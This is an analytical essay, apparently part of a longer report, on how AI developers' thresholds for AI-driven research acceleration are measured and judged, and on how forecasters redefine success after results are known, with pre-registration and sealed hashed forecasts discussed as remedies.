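The critique's estimate of roughly two years to prepare, which assumes one doubling every three and a half months, looks too long. Two months of work is 334 hours by METR's count. At that rate, the trigger would be met in mid-2027, about 17 months after Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. It would be met in March 2027 if the starting point is instead the 40.3 hours that one analysis derived for Mythos Preview in April, about 11 months earlier.

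Measuring a two-month horizon would also require much longer tasks than METR had in early 2026. Reaching that horizon on software tasks would not prove that AI was speeding up AI research, since slow, steady progress would eventually reach it too. This is a fault in the trigger if the danger lies in how fast AI capabilities change rather than in the capabilities themselves. OpenAI says it worries that self-improvement could produce new capabilities faster than its oversight can adapt, and a fixed capability level doesn't detect that.

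An independent judge would help with either kind of threshold. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological and cybersecurity risks but, according to the critique, none for self-improvement. The critique also objects to a clause that lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge for itself that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

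OpenAI moved towards fixed levels in November 2026. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants to base these thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second limitation is serious because perplexity could miss much of the progress that counts toward the 2025 threshold. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement, from o1 to o3, was between two reasoning models. Outsiders also can't verify the values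 OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code.

### Signs that come before the speed-up

A useful leading indicator has to change early and predict the later pace. OpenAI's indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, may appear too late. Large numbers of cheap agents that are good but not superhuman could speed up research a great deal, so most of the warning time may be gone by the time an agent surpasses the best human scientists. OpenAI also gave no test for recognising such an agent.

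Anthropic publishes an earlier sign, the share of its research and development that Claude "leads". Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that this share rose from zero in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude collaborated on about 90% of the work.

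This share is hard to convert into a pace. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would finish in 74% of the time, or 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require half of the work to take no time. The actual effect could be smaller, because people still have to supervise the work that Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also speeds up much of the rest.

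So far the share has not predicted the scores. It rose steeply between February and August, but the gains between Anthropic's public Mythos models from April to September were close to the old pace. Either automating these tasks had not yet affected released models, or it speeds up progress less than the share suggests. Results from later models are needed to tell which explanation is right. Until then, the share is a good reason to watch progress more closely but a poor basis for estimating its pace.

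### Whether AI caused the speed-up

A company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more compute, so a doubled pace doesn't by itself meet Anthropic's threshold, and Anthropic still has to find out what caused it. Anthropic uses the overall pace mainly to rule out AI-driven acceleration. The acceleration test is not met if capabilities are not improving at double the baseline rate and Anthropic doesn't expect them to.

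The July revision settled a difficult case, in which slower compute growth halves the pace of progress but AI tools double it again. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without those tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the slowdown from other causes could keep cancelling AI's contribution. However, if compute growth recovered, the pace would double without any earlier warning from the capability index.

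In April, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's above-trend gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its evidence included examples of work in which the model fell short of the company's research scientists and engineers, and the staff survey that estimated a fourfold productivity gain.

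Under the rule that fits Anthropic's and Todd's estimates, the pace rises with productivity to the power 0.39, so even a fourfold gain in productivity would not double the pace.

| Estimate | Gain in productivity | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, with Opus 4.6 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic staff, with Mythos Preview | 4 times | 1.7 times |
| Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
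| Needed to double the pace | 5.9 times | 2 times |

The dates make it even less likely that AI caused the April jump. Anthropic's staff could not use Mythos Preview widely until 24 February, and an early version already existed by then. They did the research behind it with Opus 4.6 and older models, so the relevant gain is at most about twofold. A twofold gain implies a pace 1.3 times the old one. The fourfold estimate applies to the models that Mythos Preview helped to build.

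Greenblatt's lower estimate makes AI an even weaker explanation for the jump. METR's criticism of an earlier staff survey makes the evidence less reliable, but doesn't show whether the true gain was higher or lower. If staff overestimated their gains, AI is even less likely to have caused the jump. But a survey this rough can't provide much reassurance about later models.

METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace, with unreleased models included, was 1.9 times the earlier pace. This is close to the threshold, but it doesn't show what caused the speed-up. The estimate also doesn't mean that METR considers the risk high. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR had by October questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low.

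Attributing a speed-up to AI will get harder. When Claude takes part in 90% of Anthropic's research, little work remains that shows how fast staff would progress without AI. Anthropic can compare its present pace with an older one, but its compute, staff numbers and methods have also changed since then. The policy partly allows for this by requiring only that AI plausibly be responsible, which is a much lower standard than proof and becomes easier to meet as Claude does more of the research.

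### The determination of November 2026

In September, Anthropic still called Mythos Preview's jump a one-time event, but cautioned that its indicators lag. At the start of November, it told investors that it might soon reach its threshold. It also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to recognise a significant acceleration and might be slow again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

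On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a further filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

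Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's future research. The policy's words "observe or expect" allow for this, so Anthropic did not have to wait through a long window to confirm a sustained doubling. This also leaves outsiders with less to check. They can use published scores to refute a claim about past progress immediately, but they can refute an expectation only if Anthropic states what pace it expects and by when.

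The determination may also have less effect than it seems to. Anthropic's strictest duties apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those it concludes have crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold but Mythos 5.2 has not, Anthropic may not yet have to get outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. The commitments to delay development are broader, because they also cover a highly capable model that Anthropic will soon develop. But the commitment for a company in the lead applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model too.

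## Redefining success after the outcome is known

A loosely worded forecast or threshold lets people decide what it meant after they know the results. Many do this without noticing, whether they are supporters defending a claim that failed or critics rejecting one that came true.

### Five ways to move the target

Suppose someone forecasts that AI progress in 2027 will be twice as fast as in 2026. The table lists five ways to change the verdict on that forecast after the outcome is known.

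| Change | To rescue a failed forecast | To condemn a successful one |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best stretch | Report only March to August, when two strong models came out | Report only the quiet autumn |
| Moving the start | Count from December 2026, to include a big jump that month | Count from February 2027, to leave out a big jump in January |
| Moving the deadline | Include a model released in February 2028 | Declare failure in September 2027 |
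| Swapping the measure | Switch from the ECI to METR's time horizon, because the horizon sped up | Switch to companies' productivity figures |
| Rereading a vague word | Take "progress" to mean how much AI researchers get done | Take "progress" to mean general intelligence |

Analysts face some of these choices even when they aren't trying to win an argument. For example, METR's doubling time depends heavily on the start date, and OpenAI and Anthropic will have to interpret "sustained" when they apply their own tests for a speed-up. Any of the five changes can be reasonable, but they become a problem when the analyst chooses which one to make based on the result.

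### How many chances a free choice gives

Suppose an analyst has three years of scores and tests each half-year for a speed-up, with a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. If progress never sped up and the six results are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26

An analyst who reports only the best half-year would find a "significant" speed-up about one time in four even if nothing had changed. If the analyst can also choose among four independent measures, there are 24 combinations of half-year and measure, and the chance rises to 71%.

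Critics can also choose which half-year to cite after seeing the results. If progress really has sped up and each half-year's test has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one of the six shows no significant speed-up is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%.

Overlap between the windows lowers the chance of at least one false success, because windows that share data tend to succeed or fail together. If every pair of windows shares half its data, six windows give about a 19% chance of at least one false success. If every pair shares 90%, the chance is about 10%. Both figures assume a one-sided test on an average of independent errors. The repeated tests that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied are overlapping windows with a common start. Five of these give a 14% chance of at least one false success, compared with 23% for five windows that share no data.

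However, allowing overlap also increases the number of possible windows. Three years contain only six separate half-years, but 31 six-month windows that begin on the first of a month. Those 31 include the original six, so the chance of at least one false success is higher than 26%. Agreement between overlapping windows is also weaker evidence, since six windows that share most of their data amount to little more than one finding.

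An analyst who reports all six windows can correct for them by dividing the 5% significance threshold by six, so each test must pass at 0.83%. If the analyst leaves some windows out of the report, readers can't correct for them.

### Hidden choices without bad intent

*HARKing: Hypothesizing After the Results are Known* (1998), by the psychologist Norbert Kerr, describes researchers who form a hypothesis after seeing their results and then present it as if they had started with it. Epoch AI also had its results when it explained the missing speed-up on WeirdML by saying that developers had not trained for its restricted setting, but it presented this as an explanation. If Epoch had presented it as a prediction, readers would have credited the explanation with passing a test it could not have failed.

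Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), showed that researchers can produce false results through choices they don't report. In a real experiment, listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" appeared to make students nearly a year and a half younger than listening to another song did. They got this impossible result by selecting among measures and groups and adjusting for the age of the students' fathers. They also simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect and counted how often a researcher free to make a given choice would find one at the 5% level.

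| Freedom | False positives | A similar choice in studying AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Report either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% | Report the ECI, the time horizon or an average |
| Add 10 people to each group if the first test fails | 7.7% | Wait for a few more models |
| Adjust for the participants' sex, or not | 11.7% | Adjust for model size, or not |
| Drop one of three groups, or not | 12.6% | Leave out one developer, or not |
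| All four | 60.7% | All four |

The last column is only an analogy, and the error rates for AI trends would differ. But the simulation shows how quickly small freedoms combine to raise the error rate.

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that an honest analyst can make this error while running only one test. Suppose an analyst notices on a chart that Anthropic's scores bend at Claude Opus 4.6 and tests for a bend there. If the scores had happened to bend at Opus 4.5, the analyst would have tested there instead. The true false-positive rate therefore depends on every bend the analyst might have noticed. The analyst discarded no other tests, so they can sincerely report that they did not search for a result.

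### What makes a change a correction

Measures sometimes contain mistakes, and refusing all changes would preserve them. METR corrected one in March 2026. Its curve-fitting had included a penalty on steep slopes, a form of regularisation, which statisticians often use to stop a curve from following noise. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow.

The effect on a strong model can be large because METR's suite has many short tasks but few long ones to constrain the far end of the curve. If a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and the slope is 1, METR's formula gives a 50% time horizon of 9 hours. With a slope of 0.9 and the same success rate on one-hour tasks, the horizon is 11.5 hours. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizon instead. METR explained later that month that removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier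 ones less. At an 89-day doubling time, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress.

METR disclosed the correction in the public update log beside its chart, with links to the code and data, and listed it among its publications in a progress report (METR, 2026). Its reason for removing the penalty did not depend on the result. It had no grounds to expect slopes near zero, so the penalty would have been just as mistaken if removing it had raised the horizons. METR also published the old and new values side by side for every model, so anyone who had relied on the old ones could see how much they changed.

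These three tests (disclosure, a reason independent of the result, and results reported both ways) apply to any change made after the outcome is known. Changes that pass all three can still introduce bias. If analysts check their work hardest after a surprisingly high score, they will find more of the mistakes that inflate scores than of those that lower them, even if every correction is sound. METR made its fix 11 days after publishing the longest horizon so far, for Claude Opus 4.6.

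METR reduced this risk by examining alternatives whether they raised or lowered its estimates. It tried about a dozen other curves, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% but raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could have justified choosing any of several curves. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gives every model the same slope. It would put Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. METR reported these results but did not switch to that curve.

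Even a good correction can change whether a forecast counts as correct. Suppose the record horizon was 15 hours at the end of February, and a correction on 3 March lowered it by 20%, to 12 hours. A forecast that the record would pass 13 hours by the end of February would have looked true for three days and then false. The forecaster would have needed to specify which version of the measure counted.

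### Kurzweil's grades for 2009

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, published a long list of predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. After the year had passed, Kurzweil (2010) divided the list into 147 predictions in *How My Predictions Are Faring* and judged 115 entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", which raised his success rate from 78% to 86%.

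For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had volunteers grade the same book. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* explains that he split the text into 172 statements and gave each of nine volunteers a list in random order. They rated the statements on a five-point scale from true to false. Another group of volunteers made a separate assessment.

| Grader | True or nearly so | False or nearly so | Partly true or undecided |
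|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Second group | 30% | 57% | 13% |

Kurzweil labeled 12 predictions "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two. He argued that a short delay left his view of the future intact, since he had made predictions for whole decades and his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. This extends the deadline, but he disclosed it and gave both totals, so readers can easily exclude the late predictions. His justification is weaker, because seeing the future more clearly than his critics doesn't mean that a predicted event had happened by 2009.

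Predictions that came true late explain only 8 points of the 44-point gap between Kurzweil and the nine volunteers. Much of the rest comes from how the graders read particular words. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, counting phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get close to that number, he counted the printer on a desk and noted that many devices contain more than one processor.

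In other cases the original wording supports him. Critics said his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards was false, but he had been describing devices that make phone calls, give directions and access the web. He had also predicted that displays projecting images onto the eye would exist, not that most people would use them. He complained, with some justification, that one commentator had listed five misses and only three successes from the whole set, which is the same selective reporting used to discredit the forecasts.

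Even the number of predictions was a matter of choice. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces an earlier tally of 108 predictions, 102 of them correct or essentially correct. Splitting sentences into separate predictions can add easy successes. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked a prediction about intelligent roads as false but had to mark as true the accompanying remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional.

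The outside grades may also be wrong. Armstrong recruited volunteers from two internet forums, and commenters suggested that the volunteers might have read vague sentences harshly or not known about recent technology. But if every undecided assessment from the nine volunteers counted in Kurzweil's favour, he would still reach only 54%. Armstrong considered even 30% much better than chance for predictions this specific, and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who assessed himself very poorly. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), volunteers judged more than half of his predictions for that year strongly wrong.

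Kurzweil accepts a stricter standard where he agreed to one in advance. In 2002 he and Mitch Kapor negotiated detailed rules for a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass the test, a machine has to pass for human in conversation. Kurzweil grants that Kapor would win if a computer first passed in 2033, although he would still call his own prediction essentially correct.

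### Amodei and 90% of the code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that a year from then AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The deadline for the 90% forecast was therefore September 2025, but he did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

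Critics took the prediction to cover all code everywhere. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded that the industry-wide change had not arrived. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, which gave the prediction an F. The chatbot estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the shortfall is too large for modest errors to explain.

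In an interview that autumn, Amodei defended a narrower version of the prediction, telling the businessman Marc Benioff that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said that it applied on many teams but not uniformly.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked that version a little over seven months after the forecast. It is unusually open about its method, stating which code should count, giving results for other interpretations, and disclosing that its author had predicted the opposite of Amodei. Its figures for Anthropic are estimates from public statements and private conversations, because Anthropic had not published a measurement.

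| Reading of "the code" | Share written by AI in autumn 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | About 40% | False |
| Code that Anthropic merges into shared programs | About 50% | False |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Possibly true |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | True |

Even on the generous reading that limits the forecast to Anthropic, the prediction failed by the usual way of counting code. Amodei's defence does not meet the tests for a correction, because he did not acknowledge that he had narrowed the claim and gave no result for the industry as a whole. But he was speaking off the cuff and, judging from the interview, may have had only a rough idea of the number. He qualified the claim when Benioff pressed him, though journalists repeated the first version.

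Some critics also changed the wording. Amodei said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within a year, but Redwood Research notes that people often repeat this as something he expected. A claim that something may happen can hardly turn out false, so that half of the forecast settles little for either side.

At least one doubter put the forecast on his calendar for a year later, expecting to laugh at it. When the date came, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (13 March 2026) reported instead that AI might well be generating 90% or more of new lines of code. This doesn't make the forecast correct, because the post gives no measurement and the 90% forecast had been due six months earlier. The post adds that AI was producing many programs that nobody would otherwise have written. The percentage can therefore rise a long way without AI replacing the same share of programmers' work.

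### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having an "intern-level research assistant by September 2026" (*Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including some work that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

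OpenAI did not extend the deadline, and its definition fits the ordinary meaning of "intern". People expect to supervise an intern, so OpenAI's admission that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention doesn't refute the claim. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had reached the result by its own metrics, with the same caveat about human help.

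The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, on what share of tasks, or with how much help. One successful three-day task might be enough to meet it, or the system might have to succeed on most such tasks. The text of the announcement gives no success rate for tasks of a few days. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July, but it used an AI agent to classify the results and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. That exclusion could matter most for the long research tasks in the definition, because they may be the hardest to judge.

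OpenAI's most widely reported figure is that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This doesn't supply the missing information, because an agent that runs for 16 hours and fails still adds two workdays to the total. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It also doesn't measure how hard the tasks were. METR warns against misreading its time horizon in the same way.

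Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. This doesn't show that OpenAI changed the goal. The 2025 announcement gave little more than a job title and a date, so there was almost no definition to change. OpenAI may well have met the goal, and it called its measurements preliminary. But outsiders can't tell what results would have led it to announce a miss. Its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will have the same weakness unless OpenAI adds a pass mark.

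### Sceptics and the Winograd schemas

Sceptics about AI also revise tests after the result. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed an alternative to the Turing test, based on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The system must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "big" to "small" reverses the answer, which makes the answer hard to guess from word associations. Levesque and his colleagues claimed that any system that answered such questions correctly would very probably be showing behaviour we would call thinking in a person.

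By 2019, language models had passed 90% accuracy on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a score that had once been considered strong evidence of thinking. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023), which Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote, acknowledged this result but denied that the models had shown human-like common sense.

They made the change openly, and the title concedes the result. They also had a substantive reason, since the 2012 proposal had assumed that statistical patterns in large collections of text would not be enough to solve the sentences, and models trained on such text then solved most of them. But that reason isn't fully independent of the result, because a critic could make the same objection to any test that a language model passes. The fairest reading is that AI systems largely met the challenge and that its designers had been wrong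 about what success would prove. That mistake is a reason to give less weight to a sceptic's next test, unless the sceptic commits beforehand to what a pass would show.

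## Recording a forecast and its test in advance

Committing to a test prevents later reinterpretation only if other people can check what the forecaster promised and when. Pre-registration makes that check possible. Medicine adopted it early, and ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of medical trials, opened in 2000. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) says the registry has over half a million entries and argues that AI researchers should adopt pre-registration too.

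### Writing, dating and reporting

The forecaster starts by writing down the claim and the analysis that will test it. For a claim about the pace of AI progress, they have to record the forecast, which models to include, how to fit the trend line, and what result would count against the claim.

A loose plan lets researchers choose which result to report. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on how widely people share social media posts. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be right nearly 100% of the time, because very few posts do. When researchers used the same data to predict the number of re-posts, they could explain only about 35% of the variation. A plan to "test whether re-posts are predictable" would let them report either figure.

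Next, the forecaster files the plan with a third party that records the date. Many researchers use OSF Registries or AsPredicted, which timestamp the plan and let its author delay publication. Hofman and colleagues suggest that programmers could simply commit the plan to their code repository. But the date on a commit comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to any day. Outsiders should rely only on a date recorded by someone else, such as the company that hosts the repository.

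When the result is known, the forecaster reports the planned analysis, whatever it shows, and lists and explains every departure from the plan. Some departures are sensible, for example when the publisher of an index has corrected a mistake in it, but readers need to know about them.

### Sealed forecasts

A developer that expects its next model to score 170 on a public index may want to keep that forecast secret from its rivals for a while. It can still prove later that it made the forecast if it saves the forecast in a file and publishes a cryptographic hash of that file before the outcome is known. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. Once the developer releases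 the file, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the file existed by the time the developer published the hash.

Rivals may be able to work out a short forecast from its hash. If they suspect that the file contains one standard sentence and a whole number between 150 and 200, they can hash all 51 versions in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

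Astronomers once used anagrams for a similar purpose. In 1610 Galileo circulated a scrambled Latin sentence to establish that he was the first to see something odd about Saturn. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a different sentence, about two moons of Mars. An anagram can fit more than one claim, which in practice isn't a problem with a modern hash.

A hash proves that one file existed, but not how many others the forecaster sealed. Someone can fake a correct forecast of ten yes-or-no questions by sealing 1,024 files, one for each combination of answers, and opening only the one that turns out right, which will have a genuine hash. Faking a forecast of a single number takes far fewer files. If the pace of the ECI in 2027 is almost certain to fall between 0 and 40 points a year, 20 files cover the range in steps of 2 points.

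To rule this out, the forecaster has to commit to the whole set of predictions. One way is to publish a single hash under a known name, state that it covers all of their predictions on the question, and promise a date for releasing the hashed file. Readers can then count an unreleased file as a failed forecast. A registry can also release the file itself. OSF makes embargoed plans public after at most four years, while AsPredicted lets an author keep a plan private indefinitely. Neither measure stops someone from using several names, so a sealed forecast is more credible from a person or company with a reputation to lose.

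### Does it matter which came first?

All of this assumes that a result predicted in advance deserves more weight than one that somebody explained afterwards. Philosophers have disputed this for a long time, and there is a simple argument against it:

1. How strongly a result supports a hypothesis depends on how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with and on how probable it makes the result, compared with its rivals.
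2. Both of these are the same whether someone thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the result.
3. The order therefore makes no difference to the support.

John Maynard Keynes accepted this conclusion. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

A case from the philosopher Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) makes the conclusion hard to accept. One person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and then predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down the same 99 results after seeing them, then also predicts heads for the hundredth. Both have the same hypothesis about all 100 tosses, and the same 99 results agree with it. Yet almost anyone would bet on the first person's hundredth prediction and treat the second person's as a guess.

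The obvious explanation is that 99 correct calls suggest the caller has some way of knowing how the coin will land. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober developed a more specific version of this idea in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor, who builds a theory from part of the data and uses it to predict the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who builds hers from all of the data. A flexible enough theory can fit the noise in a data set as well as the real pattern. Such an overfitted theory matches the old data closely but predicts new data badly. Annie's close fit could come from the pattern or from the noise. Penny could not have fitted noise she had not seen, so her correct predictions are evidence that she found the pattern.

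Suppose half of the published curves of AI progress are overfitted. Sound and overfitted curves alike match past scores, so a good match leaves the probability that a curve is sound at 50%. If a sound curve predicts the next score to within its stated error 80% of the time and an overfitted curve does so 20% of the time, one correct forecast raises that probability to 80%.

Penny's advantage disappears if the reader can see how Annie worked. If Annie penalised needless parameters, for example by using the AIC, she also guarded against overfitting. Because she had more data, her theory may then deserve more confidence than Penny's. On Hitchcock and Sober's account, accommodation is a poor method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Keynes's conclusion therefore holds only for a reader who knows everything about how the analyst reached the hypothesis.

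Readers of trend analyses almost never see the windows and measures that the analyst tried and dropped. The AIC and BIC penalise the parameters of the published curve, but they can't penalise those dropped attempts. If the analyst published every attempt, it would matter much less whether they chose the analysis before or after seeing the result. Publishing a dated plan in advance takes less work, and it shows that the analyst did not use the result to choose among windows and measures.

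*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), by Aba Szollosi and colleagues, argues that registering a badly reasoned hypothesis does not improve the reasoning. A registered forecast that the ECI will rise next year would probably come true on almost any account of AI progress, so its success would support none of them in particular. A forecast can support one account over its rivals only if the rivals imply a different outcome.

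### What happened when other fields registered their plans

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared heart trials from before and after registration in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. The 55 large trials tested drugs and dietary supplements, and the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had supported them between 1970 and 2012. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

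None of the earlier trials had registered a main outcome in advance, and all of the later ones had. The drop is still hard to interpret, because anything else that changed around 2000 could also have caused it. Doctors were treating heart disease better by then, so a new drug had less room to improve on ordinary care. Researchers may also have already found the treatments with the largest effects. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations, changes in how often trials used a placebo and in industry funding, and neither accounted for the drop.

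They also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the registered one, which is better evidence that registration mattered. If the trial researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they could have presented about half of these trials as successes, close to the share before 2000.

Some psychology journals publish registered reports, for which reviewers assess the plan and the journal agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles from the same period that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

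The gap is too large to be chance, but registered reports differ from ordinary articles in other ways besides having a dated plan. Because the journal promises to publish, negative results no longer go unpublished, and the reviewers may improve the design. Authors may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often because someone had questioned the original finding. Even among the new studies, only about half of the hypotheses were supported.

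Studies find that registration has a much weaker effect when it comes without a promise to publish. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. But in *Preregistration in Practice* (2024), Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones without a registered plan, and found no difference in effect sizes or in the share of null results. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and more of them had calculated beforehand how large a sample they needed. In economics, Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials for *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024). Registration alone made no meaningful difference to how many results were barely statistically significant. Trials with a complete analysis plan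 showed fewer signs that results had been selected for significance.

One likely reason is that many researchers depart from their plans without saying so. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (2021), by Aline Claesen and colleagues, checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely, and one disclosed all of its departures. The other 24 had at least one undisclosed departure, and nine of those disclosed none. *COMPare* (2019), by Ben Goldacre and colleagues, found much the same in medicine, where registration is older and often compulsory. It compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their registered plans and found that 58 needed a correction. On average, each trial added more than five undeclared outcomes.

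These comparisons can't show how much registration improves research. Careful researchers may be more likely to register, which would make registration look more effective than it is. A fall in positive results is an improvement only if the missing results would have been false, and none of these studies could establish that directly. A narrower lesson for AI forecasts is fairly well supported: a date stamp does little unless the plan is detailed and someone compares it with the final report.

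### Two forms for machine learning

Machine-learning researchers already guard against overfitting by fitting a model on training data, comparing versions of it on validation data, and then measuring its accuracy once on test data they have kept apart. This safeguard fails if they adjust the model after seeing the test result and test again.

Hofman and colleagues therefore split the registration into two forms. Researchers complete the first before any training, stating the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the measure of success and the simpler models they will use for comparison. They complete the second after choosing a model but before testing it, recording the final method, any changes since the first form and whether anyone has already looked at the test data. An analyst of AI trends could likewise complete one form before fitting curves to past scores and another before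 the next models come out.

The team tried the forms on six doctoral students in individual 90-minute sessions. Each student filled in the forms and trained a model to predict depression in teenagers from an American school survey. The students could choose which of 12 survey answers to predict, and several had to be reminded to commit to their choices before training. One registered a plan to replace missing answers with the average and later decided the most common answer would work better, but kept to the plan.

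At the end of each session, the researchers asked the students what they would do if the test accuracy came out lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described going back to the test data in ways that would make the reported accuracy too high unless they disclosed every step. All three had just used a procedure designed to prevent such misuse of the test data, and two had praised its benefits. This suggests that filling in a form doesn't teach people why the form exists, but the trial was tiny and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the forms improve results.

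The trial's design also helps answer the objection that analysts already know part of the data. Before the session, Hofman and colleagues gave the students training data with the outcomes shuffled. The students could see how many answers were missing and how the rest were distributed, but not which answers were associated with depression. An analyst of AI progress could similarly shuffle the scores among the release dates, write and debug the whole analysis on the shuffled data, and register it before running it on the real scores.

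Shuffling doesn't work on people who have already seen the chart. Most people forecasting future scores don't have this problem, because they can't have seen the results yet. Staff at AI developers are an exception, because they may know how an unreleased model performs months before the public does. A developer that registers a forecast about its own models should state which results it already has.

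### Plans for a field that moves quickly

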